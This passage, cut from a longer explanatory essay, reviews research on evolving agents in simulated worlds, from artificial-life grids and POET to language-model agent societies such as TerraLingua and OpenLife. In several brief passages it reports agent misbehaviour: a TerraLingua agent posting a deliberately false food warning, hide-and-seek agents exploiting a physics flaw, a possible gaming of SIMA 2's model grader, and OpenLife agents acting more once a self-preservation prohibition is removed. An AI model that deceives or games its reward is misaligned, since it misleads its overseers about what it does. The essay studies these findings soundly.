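1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16

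If each patch has an even chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 16 patches in a 512-by-512 world succeeds is above 99.99%. The even chance is an assumption, but this explanation fits the results well under it. If the explanation is right, a larger world mostly makes evolution more likely to find what a small world could have found with luck.

The number of agents a world can feed seems to matter more than the number it starts with. In 256-by-256 worlds with a compass, populations that started with 128 agents mined as often as those that started with 8,192, because within 50,000 steps they had all reached a similar size. Raising the share of cells that started with biomass from one in sixteen to one in two increased the average peak population from about 1,600 to 5,400, and made mining more reliable and extinction rarer. A larger area may therefore help partly because it feeds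 more agents, although extra food also makes it easier to survive.

The results with networks of different sizes matter more for anyone who hopes to evolve large brains. In 256-by-256 worlds, every population with the smallest networks (about 8,000 parameters) died out, as did half of those with the largest (about 78,000). In 512-by-512 worlds, both kinds mined consistently. Bejjani and colleagues suspect that small networks have few good solutions to find, while large networks have so many possible settings that the search takes longer. A larger world produces more mutants, and a successful one takes longer to spread, so other designs survive longer. This fits the results from Geb, where complexity kept growing only when the limits on population and brain size rose together. But the team does not report that the large networks did anything the medium ones could not.

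### Sight and attack

The team tested eyesight in an ocean world where agents could attack one another. All the agents had a compass, but only some could see. The table shows averages over four runs of each kind.

| Grid | Population, sighted | Population, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
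| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Sighted agents spent less time moving and more time eating than blind ones, so they had evidently evolved to find food by sight. The sighted population was 1.3 times the size of the blind one in the smallest of these worlds and 2.8 times the size in the largest, so agents in larger worlds seem to have evolved to use their eyes better.

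However, the gap grew only because the blind agents did worse. Sighted populations had about one agent per 15 cells in the smallest of these worlds and one per 17 in the largest, while blind populations fell from one per 19 cells to one per 46. The sighted agents therefore used their eyes about equally well at every size, though their populations varied less from run to run in the larger worlds.

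Attacks are harder to interpret. Sighted agents attacked rarely and made about three kills for every four attacks, which Bejjani and colleagues take as a sign that the agents had specialised in predation. But blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, averaging more than one kill per attack in two runs, and the team cannot be sure why. Blind agents often clustered in corners, and an attack covers nine cells, so an agent that strikes at random in a crowd can kill several others. Sighted agents hardly ever formed such clusters, perhaps because they had evolved to avoid one another.

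According to the main text, the blind agents had high kill rates in large worlds, but the averages in the table are higher for small worlds. Crowding might explain this too, because the corners make up a larger part of a small world. The sighted agents also had a slightly lower kill rate in larger worlds, so there is no evidence that these worlds produced better hunters.

The team also varied how far agents could see. A three-by-three view helped much less than a seven-by-seven one, but a nine-by-nine view gave no further benefit. Bejjani and colleagues point out that these agents have no memory, so something at the edge of their view rarely affects what they should do next.

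### What the runs cost

These are some of the few evolutionary runs with public data on how much compute scaling up takes. The table shows how long 2 million steps take on one H100 chip.

| Grid | Beach | Ocean, with sight and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.7 hours | 0.7 hours |
| 128 × 128 | 1.0 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 256 × 256 | 1.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 512 × 512 | 2.9 hours | 3.9 hours |
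| 1024 × 1024 | 10.1 hours | 13.9 hours |

The largest world has 256 times the area of the smallest but takes only 14 to 20 times as long to run, presumably because a small world leaves much of the chip idle. This advantage nearly disappears at the largest sizes, where the last fourfold increase in area made runs about 3.5 times as long. The largest runs also used about 60 gigabytes, most of an H100's memory, so a much larger world would need more than one chip.

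Very little of the chip's capacity went into the agents' thinking. If each number in a network requires one multiplication and one addition per step, the largest ocean world needed

63,000 agents × 45,000 FLOP × 2 × 10⁶ steps ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

An H100 running at full speed could do about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the same 14 hours, nearly 10,000 times as much. The rest of the time went into simulating the world, moving data and waiting. One likely reason for the gap is that every agent has a different network. A chip that runs an ordinary AI model can load one set of numbers and use it for many inputs at once, but here it has to load a different set for each agent. So an estimate that counts only the operations in the brains, as Cotra's does, could be far too low for a real project on today's chips.

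Computers can already simulate huge numbers of simpler organisms. A talk in the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Neocortex Seminar Series* describes ways to track ancestry across trillions of simulated organisms on the Wafer-Scale Engine, a computer chip made from a whole silicon wafer. But each of the chip's processors has little memory, which limits how complex the organisms can be.

### DIRT and the plans for larger worlds

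The Harvard team's simulator, the Distributed Intelligent Replicator Toolkit (DIRT), can run much richer worlds than the ones in these experiments. In *DIRT*, Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues describe rain, seasons, day and night, and smells and sounds that agents can produce and sense. Agents can inherit traits such as speed, toughness and attack strength, and the experimenter can make each trait require extra energy or biomass. The simulator leaves the rules for inheritance and learning to its users, so the same world could hold agents that learn. In the experiments on mining and sight, the agents had identical bodies apart from their colour and could not smell or hear.

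DIRT also lets researchers take individual agents out of a world and test them in a small controlled one, for example to see how quickly they find food. Giving the same test to agents from large and small worlds would be the most direct way to find out whether larger worlds produce more capable agents. Bejjani and colleagues do not report doing this, and their measurements are of whole populations.

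According to John, the team is now working on spreading a single world across several chips so that agents can interact over larger areas and longer periods. Walsman wants to know what it takes to evolve something like an octopus or a bird, and whether that requires an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one. He does not expect the work to produce a new way of building AI soon. The nearer-term hope, similar to Yaeger's in 1994, is to create virtual lab rats that scientists can study.

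### JaxLife: skipping the physics

Another way to use faster chips is to give agents more to do. Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) based *JaxLife*, a simulated world built at the University of Oxford, on the idea that humans are set apart by culture, the knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations. They assume that agents can develop advanced reasoning without first evolving bodies, basic movement or perception, so their world leaves out most of physics and chemistry. It also adds machines that agents can program.

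The agents live on a map where food grows at different rates in different places. They can move, eat, reproduce, send messages and spend energy to change the land, for example by making it more fertile. Their networks do not change during their lives but have a memory, which those in the Harvard worlds lack. The robots do not reproduce or need energy, but can otherwise take the same actions as the agents. Each robot has a program and a memory. At every step, it decides what to do by combining its memory with messages from the two nearest agents or robots. A message sent directly to a robot replaces its program.

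Lu and colleagues programmed robots by hand to show what this allows. One moved across the map making the land more fertile, another patrolled back and forth, and a third carried agents more efficiently than they could walk. A chain of robots could also pass a signal across the map.

They also proved that the robots can, in principle, compute anything a computer can. The proof uses Rule 110, a cellular automaton that consists of a single row of zeros and ones. Each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

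| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mathematician Matthew Cook had already proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if it starts with the right row of cells. In JaxLife, a row of robots can run the rule. Each robot stores the value of one cell, reads its neighbours' values, looks up its new value, records it on the ground and moves forward one place. The proof that JaxLife can therefore carry out any computation requires an infinitely large world, as such proofs usually do.

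The proof makes it less likely that the robots will limit what agents can eventually build, but it doesn't show whether agents will evolve to build it. The puzzle game Baba Is You can also run Rule 110, and that is no reason to expect its characters to invent mathematics. The evolved agents in JaxLife did nothing close to running Rule 110.

A simple kind of farming appeared in a run with 128 agents and 32 robots. At first the world looked random. Then agents began to travel along diagonal stripes of land that produced extra food, and robots moved along the same stripes and helped make them fertile. The population's energy use rose sharply. Later the stripes collapsed and energy use fell, so if this was culture, it did not accumulate. Lu and colleagues also describe it as tool use, but they do not report a run without robots, which would have shown how much the robots contributed.

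They also found some evidence of communication. They measured how much an agent's actions would change if the messages it received were slightly different, and in most settings this sensitivity rose over time. This shows that messages could influence agents, but not that the messages meant anything.

Lu and colleagues then ran the world with between 32 and 256 agents, for 65,536 steps on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. With 32 agents, no meaningful patterns appeared. Larger populations formed patterns across the map, but with 256 agents the population went through booms and sharp declines as it exhausted its main food source. The land tended to become less fertile, and the agents paid almost no attention to messages.

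This is nearly the opposite of the Harvard result, where more agents meant more stability. That may be because the Harvard team enlarged the world along with the population, while Lu and colleagues describe changing only the number of agents. Adding agents without adding land mostly means that more agents have to share the same food. Lu and colleagues also warn that their results vary greatly with the starting conditions, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

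### Memory, learning and harder worlds

A mining agent in the Harvard worlds cannot remember where it found food a moment ago. Memory would probably be useful there. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) studied agents with memory in ForageWorld, where they had to explore, find patches of food and survive. Through reinforcement learning, the agents came to remember several things about each patch and to plan where to go next. This shows that foraging can reward memory and planning, but not that mutation and selection would produce them. JaxLife combined memory with evolution but did not compare agents with and without memory.

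Nobody has yet tested lifetime learning at the Harvard scale either. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) compares rules for how networks change and what offspring inherit, in a world of 100 by 100 cells. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), agents can change their own networks by reflecting on their behaviour and can teach one another, but the world holds at most 61 agents. Learning might make a large world less necessary, because one agent could try many behaviours in its lifetime, or it might require a large world if the genes for learning well are rare.

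These large worlds also have very easy physics, in which an agent moves by choosing "forward", much as PolyWorld's creatures did. Tensen, Regan and colleagues, including Chan and Stanley, argue in *Microcosmos* (2026) that artificial life needs both realistic physics and large populations, and that most simulators offer only one of them. Their creatures are flexible chains that must bend to swim through a two-dimensional fluid. In the simulator, as in any very thick fluid, a stroke that looks the same played backwards produces no net movement. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of particles, which is encouraging for large worlds. So far, however, the team has mostly used the simulator to search for good shapes and swimming styles, not to let a large population evolve by itself.

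The lack of longer runs would be the easiest of these gaps to fill. In the beach run that the Harvard team describes in detail, the miners had cleared the land by step 200,000, and the team reports only minor changes over the remaining 1.8 million steps. The run seems to have stalled, but the team did not measure novelty, and PolyWorld's runs sometimes resumed progress after a long pause. Running the largest beach world for ten times as long would take about four days on one chip.

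## Does it help if the world changes along with its inhabitants?

In changing worlds, agents have learned skills that the same training methods failed to teach them directly. The changes help as long as they bring new problems. In the best-studied systems, the designers' choices limited how many new problems there could be. Most of these agents learned through training rather than evolution.

In most of the worlds described so far, the landscape and rules stayed the same throughout a run. Once the inhabitants have adapted to them, new problems can come only from other inhabitants. In Chromaria, for example, each planted creature gave later ones new colours to match. But the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) argues in *AI-GAs* that changing rivals are not enough if everything else is fixed. A program that plays Go against itself meets better and better opponents, but it will never learn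 to drive or write poetry, because nothing in Go requires either.

### AI-generating algorithms

Clune saw most AI research as a search for the building blocks of intelligence, which somebody would later have to fit together. He proposed looking instead for an AI-generating algorithm, a program that starts simple and produces general AI by itself. It would have to automate three jobs that people usually do by hand:

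1. designing the architecture, meaning which parts a neural network has and how they connect
2. designing the learning algorithm, which determines how the network changes with experience
3. creating the environments in which the network learns, and presenting them in a useful order.

Evolution did all three jobs on Earth. Researchers have worked on the first two for decades, but Clune thought the third was the least studied and probably the hardest. He objects to calling his approach evolutionary, because other search methods could do the same jobs. The third job still matters for a simulated planet, because evolved creatures need a supply of suitable problems as much as trained ones do.

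Clune prefers to create such environments with a program that keeps inventing new ones and finding agents that can cope with them. He expects that general intelligence will eventually be the solution to one of them. The more obvious method is to define intelligence and reward whatever environment increases it, but he expects this to fail for ambitious goals. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, in which someone gives IQ tests to bacteria and breeds the best scorers. The scores are no help because every bacterium gets zero.

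That program needs a way of describing environments, and it can only produce environments that it can describe. A program that can describe only obstacle courses will never produce a door, a lake or a game of chess. Clune calls a way of describing environments "Darwin Complete" if it can express every possible learning environment. The name comes from "Turing complete", which describes a system that can carry out any computation. Some neural networks are Turing complete, so such a network could in principle generate any environment.

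We can't infer much from this about what a search will find, just as we can't from the fact that the robots in JaxLife could in principle compute anything. Nearly all possible environments are presumably useless for learning. Clune accepts that the space might be too large to search, and suggests it may be better to generate only worlds with physics something like our own.

### POET: obstacle courses that have offspring

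Clune's group, then at Uber AI Labs, took a first step towards the third job with a much narrower set of environments. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them.

The walker moves through a two-dimensional world seen from the side. It has motors at its hips and knees, ten range sensors for the ground ahead, and a small neural network with about 2,800 adjustable numbers. Its body never changes. A short list of numbers describes each course: how high the stumps are, how wide the gaps are, the height and number of any steps, and how rough the ground is. The walker scores points mainly for moving forward, with small deductions for tilting and effort, and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least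 230 points.

A run begins with flat ground and a walker whose network is random. POET then repeats four steps:

1. **Mutate.** Once a walker scores at least 200 on its course, that course can have offspring, which are copies with small random changes such as a wider gap.
2. **Filter.** POET tries out the new courses with existing walkers. It discards a course if the score is below 50, which suggests that it is too hard, or above 300, which suggests that it is too easy. Among the rest, it favours courses unlike those it already has. It keeps up to 20 courses active and retires the oldest to make room.
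3. **Train.** Each course has its own walker, which keeps practising there.
4. **Transfer.** From time to time, walkers from the other courses try each course. If one of them does better than the resident, a copy of it takes over.

The training method is called evolution strategies. The program makes 512 copies of a walker's network, each with slightly different numbers, and tests them all. It then moves the original network towards the changes that scored well:

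*θ* ← *θ* + *α* · (1/*nσ*) · Σ *Eᵢεᵢ*

Here *θ* is the list of numbers in the network, *εᵢ* is the random change in copy *i*, *Eᵢ* is that copy's score, *n* is the number of copies, *σ* is the typical size of the changes and *α* controls how far the network moves. The program discards the copies after each step and keeps a single network per course, so the copies have no offspring, despite the method's name. In POET, the courses are more like an evolving population than the walkers are.

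### Could the walkers have learned without it?

Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had generated and solved, one with gaps, one with rough ground and one with stumps. They trained new walkers directly on each with the same training method. The best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling but none for standing still.

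For a fairer comparison, the team started new walkers on flat ground and gradually made the obstacles harder until they matched one of POET's courses. This often worked for the easiest courses tested but failed for the harder ones. It fell furthest short on the courses the team classed as "extremely challenging", which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

The likely reason is that the best preparation for a course is sometimes a harder one, which a person designing the lessons would be unlikely to include. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET put a copy of it on an offspring of that course with small stumps, where it kept tripping. After several hundred rounds of training, the copy learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred it back to the flat ground, where it replaced the crouching walker and, with further training,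 scored 349. When the team instead kept the crouching walker on flat ground for the same total training time, it scored only 309.

When the team switched off transfers, POET did not produce or solve any extremely challenging courses. This is the best evidence that the walkers benefited from having many courses at once, not just from courses that gradually got harder.

The comparison with direct training has two weaknesses. First, POET had already solved all the test courses, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course that somebody else chooses. Second, they gave the gradual lessons as much training as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to the target. That total excludes the training POET was doing at the same time on up to 19 other courses, some of which may have been necessary. A POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

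### A wider range of courses

The original POET could only combine a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size, so it was bound to run out of new courses. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), uses a second small neural network to generate the ground. The network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add neurons and connections to it, so the landscapes begin as simple slopes and can become more intricate as the network grows.

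This created a difficulty, because the old way of judging whether a course was new compared stump heights and gap widths, and a freely drawn landscape has neither. The team's solution was to compare how courses rank the walkers. Suppose three walkers finish in the order A, B, C on flat ground, and C, B, A on a course with stumps, because C walks inefficiently with one leg in the air. The program converts the ranks into numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives (0.5, 0, −0.5) for the flat ground and (−0.5, 0, 0.5) for the stumps. The distance between the two courses is

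√(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.4

A third course that ranked the walkers A, B, C would be at distance zero from the flat ground, however different it looked. The measure can be used with any kind of environment that gives scores, not just obstacle courses. On the original courses, POET needed 82% more computation with this measure than with the hand-made one to reach the same difficulty and variety.

The team also made transfers harder, because some newcomers had been replacing residents after a single lucky score. The share of residents replaced by newcomers fell from about 50% to 22%. POET reached the same results with a fifth less computation, so many of the original transfers had evidently been unnecessary.

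To find out whether a run was still producing anything new, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers produced so far, including retired ones, and that some walker eventually solved. Bedau and Packard's statistics count any component that lasts. The new count leaves out impossible courses and old problems in a new form, so it better tests whether the agents still have something to learn.

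By this count, the original POET stopped making progress after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET was still adding courses when its runs ended at 60,000, although more slowly after 30,000. The team attributes the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to solve. Besides a wider range of landscapes, Enhanced POET had a new novelty measure and transfer rule, but when the team tested those two changes separately, they mainly affected how much computation was needed. The landscapes are therefore the most likely reason that Enhanced POET kept making progress for longer.

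This is some of the clearest evidence that a stall can come from a shortage of problems, since the agents had the same bodies and network size in both versions. But the team expects even the enhanced version to stall once it has covered every kind of ground that this walker can physically cross. The walkers also tended to specialize in one kind of course, so a longer run produces more walkers but not necessarily one that can handle any course it meets.

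### When opponents create the problems

Competition can produce new problems without a program that designs them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI project in which agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, several movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

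The hiders scored 1 point for every moment they were all out of sight and lost 1 for every moment a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the reverse. For the first 40% of each game, nobody scored and the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Touching a box or a ramp earned no reward.

Six strategies appeared in turn, and each of the later ones was a response to what the other team had learned.

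| Team | Strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Chase and run away | Few |
| Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it | About 25 million |
| Seekers | Use a ramp to climb into the shelter | About 100 million |
| Hiders | Lock the ramps far from the shelter first | About 110 million |
| Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter | About 380 million |
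| Hiders | Lock every box before building | Later still |

In a timed run with the standard settings, the agents needed 132 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth strategy. With much smaller batches of experience for each update, training never settled. Fewer strategies appeared when the team varied the rooms and objects less from one game to the next.

These agents learned by reinforcement learning rather than by evolving, with no births, deaths or mutations. In the main experiments they all used the same network, so the hiders and seekers were not separate populations. The results show what agents can learn from an arms race when they already have a powerful way of learning, a memory and ready-made information about the position and speed of the objects they can see.

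The arms race also came to an end. Baker and colleagues think the game probably has no strategies beyond these six. They had expected the arms race to end at the fourth, and the fifth depended on an oversight in the design. An agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so one that stood on a box and held it could make the box slide. Without that oversight, the known sequence would have stopped after about 110 million games.

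The team then tested whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game. It gave the agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared them with untrained agents and with agents trained to explore out of curiosity. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, including remembering where they had started. But they were slightly worse than the curious agents at keeping track of hidden boxes. They also learned to build a shelter around a post a little more slowly than untrained agents, although building shelters had been their main activity for hundreds of millions of games. They seem to have learned how to win at hide-and-seek, but not a building skill they could easily use for other purposes.

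XLand, a later project at DeepMind, varied the games as well as the rooms. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a large range of computer-generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games in which agents trained by reinforcement learning over a series of generations. Each generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous one, rather than by inheriting a mutated genome as in biological evolution. The agents became competent at a wide range of games they had not met in training, and failed completely on only a small percentage. Their abilities were much broader than those of the hide-and-seek agents, which suggests that more varied problems produce more general agents.

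### Worlds that a neural network generates

In all these projects, programmers wrote the physics and decided which objects could exist. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model from 2025, instead uses a neural network to predict what a user should see next. Given a written description or a starting image, it generates a realistic scene that the user can move through with a keyboard and mouse.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, used Genie 3 to train an agent. The agent, SIMA 2, is based on Gemini, Google's language model, which can also interpret images. The agent watches the screen and presses keys, as a human player would. In the full version of the training loop, one copy of Gemini suggests tasks that look achievable, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another copy watches the video and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts.

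The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not played before. On a fixed list of tasks, SIMA 2 reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter at first and on all of them eventually. Its average score rose above that of people who had played the game for several hours. When Gemini also chose the tasks, SIMA 2 learned enough to build a shelter within an hour when people told it what to do next.

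In the Genie 3 experiment, the team trained SIMA 2 in city scenes and tested it in natural ones. Most tasks involved finding something and going to it, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom in the wild. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The improvement in natural scenes matters more, because it shows that SIMA 2 had not simply memorised the city scenes.

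The SIMA Team describes this as a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside the kind of universal world generator that Clune had proposed. The demonstration was small, and the team does not say how many worlds it used. The worlds and tasks came from a prepared set, whereas POET kept making new courses in response to what its walkers could do. The generator was also not fully universal, since the agent received only pictures, and Clune's idea included sound, touch and even mathematics.

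SIMA 2 had already learned its basic abilities from many recordings of people playing hand-built games before it trained in the generated worlds. Without training on those recordings, the same kind of Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in the hand-built games. The team had adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, but an agent that trains on Gemini's scores may still learn to get high scores without completing the task.

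Generated worlds can therefore already replace some hand-built ones for practising how to find and reach things. They are much less obviously suited to evolution, because an evolving population has to share one lasting world, with a reliable record of what each creature has eaten and how much energy it has left. An ordinary simulator stores these as numbers, but a network that predicts pictures need not keep any such record, so food eaten in one scene may reappear in the next. Sims's swimmers exploited tiny errors in an ordinary physics simulator, and creatures in a predicted world would probably find many more to exploit. Running such a world could also take a lot of computation, because a large network would have to generate everything that every creature sees.

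One compromise would be to design the landscape with a generator and run it in an ordinary simulator. This would give up some variety in exchange for consistent rules.

### Deciding what is too easy or too hard

Even a generator that could produce any world would need a way to choose which ones to keep. POET's limits of 50 and 300 points were set by hand and suit one scoring system for one walker. POET discards a course on which the walkers score 40, even if they could have solved it with a little training. An earlier system by Brant and Stanley was stricter and kept a new maze only if an existing agent could already solve it, so the mazes could become harder only by chance.

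A more general method uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in a world and the score that the agent actually gets:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

If the best walker could score 300 on a course and the current one scores 100, the regret is 200. Regret is zero on an impossible course, where no walker could do better, and on a course the walker has mastered. Choosing worlds with high regret therefore avoids both the impossible and the mastered ones without fixed limits. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used this idea to choose opponents and worlds together for two-player games. As training went on, the method chose laser-tag arenas with more walls and racing tracks with more sharp bends. But nobody knows the best possible score in a new world, so the program has to estimate it.

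Clune suggests rewarding a generator for producing worlds where agents still have something to learn, and where experience of earlier worlds helps them learn it faster. He includes the second condition to exclude problems that are hard but pointless, such as memorising random numbers. He presents this as an idea to test, and thinks the question of what to reward a generator for is wide open.

All these methods also need a score for the agents. POET changed the terrain, but the agents' goal was always to reach the other end. Natural selection in the world uses no such score, and nobody checks whether a problem is suitable. If a problem is too hard, the creatures that face it die or live somewhere else. This works without a designer, but it uses a great deal of computation on creatures that fail.

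A simulated planet could combine the two. A program like POET could adjust the puzzles at each food-dispensing monolith in Crystal Nights so that some of the local creatures solved them and others did not. That would keep up the pressure to become cleverer without anyone listing the intermediate steps in advance. But the pressure would last only until the creatures had mastered every puzzle the program could generate, because after that, becoming cleverer would gain them no more food.

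## Can the process start from language models instead?

Agents that run on language models are capable from the start. In the simulated worlds built so far, such agents wrote guides, rules and manifestos and built on one another's texts. Inheritance played little part in these worlds, and it is unclear whether the agents would keep producing anything new. Language models have achieved more as a source of mutations for evolving programs, an approach that needs no simulated world.

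### What changes in the proposal

Most creatures in the earlier worlds began with almost no knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that agents in classic simulations had no background knowledge comparable to a language model's. A language model has learned from human text how to plan, bargain and explain, so these abilities don't have to evolve. The open question is whether a population of such agents keeps producing new things.

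Starting from language models is a different project from Crystal Nights, which Kokotajlo designed to find whatever ingredient of intelligence neural networks may lack. If there is such an ingredient, a population of language models starts without it, and cannot evolve it in the worlds described below because offspring run on the same kind of network as their parents and inherit only settings or text.

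Such agents also take a lot of computation. A network with 32 billion parameters does about 64 billion operations for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. That is over a million times as many as an agent in the Harvard worlds needed for a whole step, so populations of language-model agents are tiny.

### A world where agents leave notes

The most detailed experiment is TerraLingua, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Its world is a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. A run starts with 20 agents and lasts at most 3,000 steps. At every step, each agent receives a written description of its surroundings and replies with one action. It can also send a message to any agents within view.

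An agent starts with 50 units of energy and loses one at every step. It can eat food, accept energy as a gift or take it from a neighbour. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. Reproduction also uses energy. The offspring inherits numbers that describe its parent's personality traits, such as honesty, dominance and curiosity, and each number has a 50% chance of mutating. The prompt includes the agent's traits and a statement that it is free to choose its own goals.

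The network never changes, and in the standard world an agent remembers only a short note it writes to itself at each step. To pass on more than that, agents can leave texts called artifacts in the world. Each has a title, up to 500 tokens of content and a lifespan, which can be infinite. An agent that steps onto an artifact can read, rewrite, take or destroy it.

Agents used these texts to record where food was, divide up the work and set rules for sharing energy. In one run, agents wrote texts ordering everyone to report to a "command hub" and, in response, manifestos for freedom. One agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped to have a clear path there.

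### What accumulated

The team measured novelty by having Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, compare each new text with all the earlier ones in the run and score it from 0 to 5. They averaged five scores for each text. "Hello, I'm alive!", written at step 0, scored 5, and a request for energy at step 55 scored 0.2. The team then used a smaller Claude model to identify which earlier texts each writer had reused, changed or referred to, so they could trace each text's ancestry.

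Most texts scored zero. In the standard world, only about 4 in 1,000 scored above 3. The team argues that this resembles human culture, where most work is small refinement, and that the family trees matter more than the scores. The table gives averages over five runs of each kind.

| World | Steps before the population died out or the run ended | Texts per agent | Longest line of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
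| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 texts |
| Nobody can read the texts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 texts |
| No encouragement to explore | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 texts |
| Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 | 200 texts |
| The same, with plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 | 102 texts |

The second row is the most useful comparison. Agents there could write texts but never see them again, so a line of 51 texts must have come from their private notes and messages, or from mistakes by the model that drew the family trees. The standard world's 175 should therefore be compared with 51. The difference is still large, and is good evidence that agents built on texts they could read. But the populations that could not read survived longer, so there is no sign that this shared culture helped agents survive.

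*TerraLingua* concludes that a longer memory did not improve cultural development, yet the longer-memory worlds in the fourth row produced the longest lines of descent in less than half the time. Longer memories may help after all, or an agent that sees its last 20 steps may have more old texts in view, which gives the analysing model more possible ancestors to find.

Agents told to be creative wrote 9.6 texts each but hardly looked for food or reproduced. Their populations died out after an average of 108 steps, barely more than one lifetime.

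The team concludes that TerraLingua supports open-ended cultural evolution. The evidence for accumulation is fairly strong, but the evidence that it would continue is weak. According to the paper, in worlds where agents could reuse texts, the complexity of the texts either kept growing or levelled off at a higher value, and levelling off suggests a stall. The average standard run also lasted only about 17 lifetimes.

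The novelty scores are also limited because they compare a text only with others from the same run. A wiki or a manifesto may be new to the simulated world even though the language model's training data contained thousands of them. The texts also can't do anything except influence the agents that read them. One described an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents could activate to transfer 10 units of energy. It scored 4 for novelty, although no such device could work in that world. The team would like to add artifacts that change the environment, such as tools or working code, which would give later agents new problems as well as new texts to read.

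Inherited personality seems to have mattered little. When the team removed it, the texts were just as complex on average. Agents with some traits may well have left more offspring, but unlike Yaeger in PolyWorld, the team did not run a version with random births and deaths, so the experiment cannot show whether this was due to selection or luck.

### Does selection act on such agents?

Two other projects put their agents on the real internet instead of a grid. In December 2024, a team at the blockchain company Phala Network launched one of them, Spore.fun, which breeds its agents. Each agent posts on social media and issues its own cryptocurrency token, and the proceeds are meant to pay for its computing. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can produce offspring, which inherit a mutated copy of its settings, such as how often it posts. If it misses the target, it must destroy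 itself.

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, hoped that such an open environment would not stall as closed worlds like Tierra had, because traders and other internet users keep supplying new situations. They counted 13 offspring over four generations (2, 6, 4 and 1). By May 2025 all 13 had died and only the original agent was left.

The market determined which agents survived, but their inherited settings probably had little to do with the outcome. Speculators poured money into the first two offspring almost as soon as they launched. Trading bots then bought up the tokens of newborn agents and killed a whole generation. The developers wrote the defence against this, so it was not an evolved trait. Hu and Rong also report that the first two offspring had identical code but later took opposite positions on whether humans should help to design their children. The difference came from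 their experiences on social media. With only 13 births, useful mutations had almost no chance to build up anyway.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran for about twelve weeks with access to email, websites and payment services. Each agent keeps a memory and rewrites a description of itself, which it reads at the start of each session. The memory and description carry over to the agent's later sessions, but the agents do not reproduce.

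Each agent was supposed to support itself or die when its starting balance of $600 ran out. None earned enough, so the team gave them an allowance of $15 a day, which removed the only selection. On day 85 a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5. The agents became more active on their own initiative, but only after the team deleted an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told them they were artificial life. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these two changes. They also found that a model that is good at solving problems it is given is much weaker at finding the problems it needs to solve to survive.

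A much simpler experiment shows that selection can act on language-model agents. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

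Every answer earned 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. An agent that is right a fraction *a* of the time therefore makes an average profit per round of

100 − 500(1 − *a*)

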